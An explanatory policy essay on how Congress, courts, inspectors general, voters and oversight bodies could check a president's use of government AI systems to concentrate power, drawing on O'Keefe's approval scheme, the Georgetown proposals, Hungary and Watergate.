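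It is unclear whether AI will get much attention. Democratic staff told NPR that their likely priorities include the Epstein files and the president's business interests. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), a tracker of promised investigations, has a category for surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security, but its newest entries in late November concerned Nvidia. The chip maker's board had reinstated its chief executive after what the board called input from senior levels of the government. Several Republicans also demanded to know who had intervened, so a president's party may still ask questions when national security is at stake.

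The new Senate majority could refuse to confirm an agency's leaders until the agency hands over the entries it has withheld from its AI inventory. The president could respond by leaving acting officials in charge. Myers (2026) writes in *A Democratic Congress could derail major Pentagon plans* that funding fights could put Pentagon projects such as the Autonomous Warfare Command at risk.

New laws are much further off. Congress has a fast procedure for overturning agency regulations, but it does not directly cover presidential actions or national emergencies, and the president can veto the result. A White House official told Newsweek that Democrats should remember who still controls the federal government and all its powers (Gooding, 2026, *Democrats plan avalanche of subpoenas for Trump admin*).

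A power grab is most dangerous when the president's party holds both chambers, which is also when committees are least likely to issue subpoenas. A disclosure law should therefore give members of the minority party their own right to documents. A 1928 statute lets any seven members of the House oversight committee request information from an agency, but agencies have resisted these requests. A dispute over the lease for Trump's Washington hotel reached the Supreme Court in 2023 but ended before the Court ruled on whether members can sue to enforce the statute.

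### Approval before deployment

Hearings usually begin after an agency has started using a system, but O'Keefe thinks Congress should decide on it beforehand. The Senate confirms department heads because so much depends on them, and he argues that if a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who leads it.

His scheme would work in seven steps:

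1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", in which abuse would threaten the constitutional order and be hard to remedy. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. Many agencies would be exempt.
2. Congress bans AI in those areas by default. It makes standing exceptions for narrow AI systems, which are unlikely to replace many officials, and for development and testing.
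3. Agencies build and test prototypes with generous funding, and ask the relevant committees which tests they want to see.
4. The president submits a detailed proposal. It describes the models, the safeguards and the test results, and states who may operate the system, for what purposes, and which later changes are allowed.
5. The two branches negotiate, and Congress votes on an ordinary law that permits this one deployment.
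6. The law attaches conditions, such as regular reports or an expiry date. It can cancel the approval if the agency breaks any of them, or allow a small deployment at first and a larger one later.
7. Officials who wilfully deploy a system without approval face civil and criminal penalties, and so do suppliers who wilfully help them.

To cover the tax authority, the proposal would have to specify who may change the selection rules. If Congress had reserved that power for career staff and required every change to be reported, the aide's instruction would have breached the conditions of the system's approval and could have ended that approval.

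The default ban in O'Keefe's scheme works around a 1983 Supreme Court ruling that Congress cannot veto an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can then veto. Under the scheme, the president needs a new law to switch the system on, so it stays off if Congress cannot agree.

#### Gridlock and state capacity

This also leads to the main objection, which O'Keefe raises himself. Congress is unpopular and deadlocked, and it could deprive the government of useful tools simply by failing to vote. Fraud investigators might have to use outdated software while fraudsters used the best models available. O'Keefe replies that an automated executive without more aggressive oversight would be disastrous, and that early Congresses decided even the number of troops and their daily rations. These historical examples show that Congress has the authority to make such detailed decisions,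 but not that it could make them competently about AI.

Congress's workload depends on how many uses are on the protected list. Agencies labelled 445 of their AI uses high-impact in 2025, and Congress passed fewer than 300 laws on all subjects in 2023 and 2024 combined. It could not vote separately on hundreds of systems, but it might manage a dozen or two of the most dangerous. Approving routine updates in advance would save time. Replacing the underlying model should not count as routine, since the new model may give priority to different people's orders.

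A Congress friendly to the president might approve everything. In October 2025 the Republican Senate confirmed 107 nominees in a single vote. Even then, if the proposal were public, the scheme would let the opposition, journalists and courts learn what the system was for before anyone switched it on.

The penalties are probably weaker than they sound. O'Keefe compares them with those of the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money Congress has not approved. The government is not known to have convicted anyone under that law. The president's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and the president could pardon the offenders. Suppliers might take the threat more seriously because they expect to be in business under the next administration.

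The largest obstacle is enacting the default ban, because the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override a veto. Rozenshtein, who suggests a similar authorisation requirement, finds a veto-proof majority for limits on presidential power very hard to imagine. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute was a little more hopeful after the midterms, telling Stevenson that such coalitions no longer looked inconceivable for proposals that return authority to Congress. Members of both parties might find it easier to vote for a ban that started in January 2029, because neither side could be sure whose president it would restrain.

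#### A congressional AI office

Congress would need help to judge the proposals. O'Keefe suggests a Congressional AI Research Office, with separate majority and minority staffs and some shared nonpartisan experts. The majority would get more money, but the law would protect the minority's share. Staff with security clearances could examine classified systems on secure computers, check the tests that agencies and outside evaluators had run, and let members try a prototype. He does not want Congress to depend on the executive's testing centre for this work.

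Splitting a congressional office's experts into two teams with party loyalties would help prevent power grabs, because when the president's party controls Congress, the minority's experts may be the only people with both access to an AI system and a motive to look for problems. However, the two teams could easily produce contradictory reports, and members might then believe whichever suited them. A hostile majority could also close the office by cutting off its funding, as happened to the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

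### What courts can do, and when

A judge's order can take effect immediately. Judge Lin issued the injunction for Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. But Anthropic knew exactly what the government had done to it, and a person whom an AI system has selected for investigation often lacks that knowledge.

Disclosure can decide whether a lawsuit goes ahead, because federal courts hear only plaintiffs with standing, meaning they can show that the conduct they complain of has injured them or is about to. In February 2013, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that lawyers and journalists whose contacts abroad were likely targets could not challenge foreign surveillance, because they were only speculating that the government would intercept their conversations. Less than four months later, Snowden's leak let a different group of plaintiffs prove that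 the NSA had their phone records. A donor would struggle to sue over a suspicion that the tax authority's software was biased, but a log entry naming the donor's charity would help establish standing.

Plaintiffs who get into court may still not get the evidence they need. The Supreme Court recognised the state secrets privilege in 1953, when the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The justices accepted the air force's claim of secrecy without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

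Courts usually defer to the executive in emergencies, but Rozenshtein notes some famous exceptions, including the 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills and rulings on detention after the attacks of September 2001. Judges defer partly because they doubt they have the expertise to second-guess a general. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether deference would still be justified if AI gave courts comparable expertise.

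Some court orders arrive too late. On 15 March 2025 Judge James Boasberg told the government to turn round planes carrying Venezuelans it was deporting under a 1798 wartime law. Two planes already in the air flew on, and El Salvador imprisoned more than 200 men for about four months. Officials did this without AI agents, which could prepare the same paperwork for thousands of people in an afternoon.

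Three months later, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court also narrowed the orders that judges can issue. A judge can now normally protect only the people who sued, although plaintiffs can try to sue on behalf of a whole class. If software froze the bank accounts of 10,000 opposition donors and 20 of them went to court, the other 9,980 might have to wait for relief.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest research on AI tools for judges and on a new right to damages for people whose rights the government violates with AI. Government AI that automatically obeyed court orders would be a quicker remedy, but only if the agency left that feature on. A simpler remedy would be a law requiring every automated seizure or deportation to wait ten days after notice to the person concerned, so that a judge could intervene before it happened. The government would need an exception for emergencies. A president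 could abuse that exception, but would at least have to claim an emergency on the record.

### Inspectors general after the dismissals

Inspectors general can demand an agency's documents without needing standing or waiting for a lawsuit. An inspector general found the 66 AI uses that were missing from the Homeland Security inventory. Inspectors general report to Congress as well as to the agency's head, but the president can dismiss them.

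On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general. Each received the same two-sentence email, which gave "changing priorities" as the reason. All but two of the inspectors general at cabinet departments lost their jobs, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings* (Shane, 2025) reports that those at Defense and Veterans Affairs were among them. Veterans Affairs has almost half of the government's high-impact AI uses, and the Defense Department publishes no inventory of its AI uses. One of the two whom Trump kept was the inspector general at Homeland Security, whose office found the missing entries.

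The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason before removing an inspector general. Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued on 12 February. On 24 September, eight months after the firings, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had plainly broken the law but declined to reinstate them. She held that losing 30 days of work did not irreparably harm the plaintiffs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that Trump could also have dismissed them again had they been reinstated.

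This reasoning makes sense in an employment dispute, but it doesn't account for the purpose of the notice. During those 30 days, Congress could have asked what each inspector general was investigating and secured the evidence. The public lost that opportunity, and a ruling eight months later could not restore it.

Stronger legal protection may no longer be possible after the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on expert agencies. The justices voted six to three to uphold Trump's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member without cause, NPR reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). By November, an appeals court was considering removals at two more boards, according to Birle's *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (2026).

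#### The Georgetown proposals

The ruling complicates a plan that legal scholars at Georgetown University published eight weeks earlier. In *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) propose two new bodies. One, a government information commission, would collect and publish material about how agencies work, much of it automatically, so that citizens would not have to request it piece by piece. The commission would also override some exemptions to freedom of information law, including the one for trade secrets, which often covers software that agencies buy.

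An Office of Government Integrity would look for misuse of government technology, including configurations that hide unlawful conduct or concentrate undue power in one part of the executive. It would connect directly to agencies' networks and test them for weaknesses. Because the office could itself become dangerous, its staff could read systems but not alter them, and would have no direct access to citizens' personal data. They could be prosecuted for deliberately copying data out. Unalterable logs would record everything the office did, and the office would report regularly to a legislative committee.

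The office could warn Congress, the White House and the public, but not block anything. Cohen and colleagues considered placing it in Congress and decided that an independent agency would probably be a more forceful check. After the June ruling, a president could very likely dismiss the head of such an agency, so Congress is the safer place for the office. Because the office would not give orders, placing it alongside the Government Accountability Office should raise fewer constitutional problems.

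Cohen and colleagues also want agencies to publish monthly figures on matters such as tax audits, broken down by group, and to have human experts review a sample of cases without seeing the AI system's recommendation. If political donors were one of the groups, this could expose the tax authority's bias even if nobody leaked the aide's instruction. But the proposals deliberately exclude law enforcement and border control, where an executive power grab would need AI most.

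### Whether voters punish their own side

Voters, unlike inspectors general, are a check that a president cannot dismiss. In *Democracy in America?*, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020) tested how many Americans would vote against a candidate for undemocratic conduct. They asked 1,691 people to choose repeatedly between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature, and randomly varied the candidates' parties, policies and backgrounds. Some candidates also held an undemocratic position, such as wanting to close polling stations in areas that favoured the other party or thinking that a governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

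Candidates who took such a position lost about 11.7 per cent of their vote share on average. In match-ups that resembled real elections, with candidates from different parties who held typical policies, they lost only about 3.5 per cent. Strong partisans were the least likely to switch.

The difference matters a great deal to a leader deciding what to risk. Suppose a president would otherwise win by 54 per cent to 46. If 3.5 per cent of the president's supporters switched to the opponent, the president would still win with 52.1 per cent of the vote, but if 11.7 per cent switched, the president would lose with 47.7 per cent. With the smaller penalty, any leader who starts above about 51.8 per cent would still win after being found out.

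Respondents in this experiment read a plain statement of the candidate's undemocratic position beside the candidate's other views, with no denials or competing news. Real voters would hear about an AI system's instructions from sources they may not trust, so the penalty at the polls could be even smaller. It could also be larger, because a president who controls an automated police force is more frightening than an imaginary state legislator who wants fewer polling stations.

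Evidence from real elections points to an effect of similar size. Graham and Svolik examined a 2017 special election in Montana, in which the Republican candidate assaulted a reporter the day before the vote, after many people had already voted by post. He lost support mainly in politically moderate precincts, and still won. Janet Malzahn and Andrew Hall found in *Election-Denying Republican Candidates Underperformed in the 2022 Midterms* that Republicans who denied the result of the 2020 election did about three percentage points worse in statewide races than other Republicans. That was enough to matter in close races such as the one for governor of Arizona, where the Republican candidate, who had denied the result, lost by less than one point.

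Other researchers dispute the conclusions drawn about voters from such numbers. Derek Holliday and colleagues (2024), in *Uncommon and Nonpartisan*, found that large majorities in both parties oppose breaches of democratic norms. This is compatible with the small penalties, since a voter can object to polling station closures but object more to the other party's tax policy.

In *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023), Suthan Krishnarajan reports survey experiments in the United States and 22 other democracies in which people tended to see undemocratic behaviour as democratic when it produced policies they liked. If so, many of a president's supporters might read that an AI system put the president above the courts and consider this democratic.

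Voters are a weak check, and matter mostly in close elections, when a few per cent of a president's supporters can decide the result. Those supporters are probably easier to persuade when a warning comes from their own side.

### Hungary

In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, consolidated power almost entirely in public. In 2010 it won 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution without anyone else's support, which it did the following year. It also enlarged the Constitutional Court and filled the new places, put its own nominees in charge of media regulation, and redrew the electoral districts. In 2014 it won another two-thirds majority with 45 per cent of the vote.

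The government published these laws, and European legal experts criticised them in detail. One measure cut the judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 and forced out more than 200 of them at short notice. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in November 2012, but by then the government had replaced many of the judges. A transparency requirement would have added little, because the opposition could already read the laws but lacked the votes to stop them.

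In March 2025 Hungary's parliament openly passed a law that banned the Budapest Pride march and allowed the police to use AI facial recognition to identify people who attended. Around 100,000 people marched that June anyway. Publishing the law may have helped the organisers, because everyone knew about the threat and could see that others were willing to ignore it.

Information that Fidesz had not meant to publicise finally damaged it. In February 2024 journalists revealed that Hungary's president, an ally of Orbán, had pardoned a man who helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home, and she resigned. Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider, broke with the party and released a recording of his ex-wife, the former justice minister, describing officials tampering with evidence in a corruption case. On 12 April 2026 his new party, Tisza, won more than two thirds of the seats, and Orbán conceded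 defeat.

Magyar was a conservative, so people who had voted for Fidesz could punish it without supporting the left. High prices and poor public services also turned voters against the government, and nobody can say how much the scandal alone mattered. The electoral system magnified Magyar's victory, as it had Orbán's earlier ones.

Hungarian voters took 16 years to vote Orbán out. They could still do so because officials counted the ballots honestly and Orbán accepted the result. If the government had been able to identify Magyar's volunteers and open a tax investigation into each of them, the campaign might not have lasted until polling day.

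### Watergate and the Church Committee

The United States had a quicker success in the 1970s. In June 1972 burglars working for President Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. Newspapers were already reporting links between the burglary and his campaign when Nixon won 49 of 50 states that November. The Senate then voted 77 to 0 to investigate. In July 1973 a former aide told the Senate committee that Nixon secretly recorded his conversations, and a year later the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Nixon to give a prosecutor the tapes. One of them showed that he had tried to use the CIA to obstruct the FBI's investigation. Nixon resigned in August 1974, 26 months after the break-in.

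The Senate voted 82 to 4 in January 1975 to create the Church Committee, chaired by Frank Church, after The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans. The committee interviewed hundreds of witnesses and read the agencies' files. It revealed that the NSA had copied international telegrams for 30 years and that the FBI had tried to drive Martin Luther King to suicide. Rozenshtein credits the reforms that followed with placing real constraints on executive surveillance. Congress set up permanent intelligence committees and in 1978 required a court's approval for much domestic spying on foreign agents.

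This succeeded even though Democrats had only 56 senators in 1973, no more than their caucus will have in January 2027, and could not have convicted Nixon by themselves. Republicans turned against him once they heard the tape. The parties were less hostile then, and many voters split their tickets, so a Republican who opposed Nixon was less likely to lose a primary.

The White House tapes were unusually good evidence. Nixon's own recording system had made them, he handed them over when the Supreme Court ordered him to, and anyone could understand what he had said. His supporters could dispute a witness's memory more easily than a recording of his voice. Few AI records would be as clear, but a log containing an aide's typed instruction to a model would be clearer than an audit of the model's settings.

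Officials also refused orders during the Watergate investigation. In October 1973 Nixon told Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss the special prosecutor who wanted the White House tapes. Richardson refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. The public outcry forced Nixon to accept another prosecutor. If an AI system had processed the dismissal, there would have been no refusals or resignations for the public to react to.

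The Church Committee had a different advantage, because the abuses it uncovered had taken place under presidents of both parties. Members could condemn them without asking their voters to punish only their own party. Hungary's opposition lacked this advantage because one party, which was still in power, had passed every disputed law after 2010.

Most of the American reforms came after Nixon resigned and voters enlarged the Democratic majorities. Congress strengthened the Freedom of Information Act in late 1974 by overriding President Ford's veto, and passed the Inspector General Act in 1978. Law and Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* recounts how Judge Reyes began her 2025 ruling with this history before finding that she could not reinstate the inspectors general.
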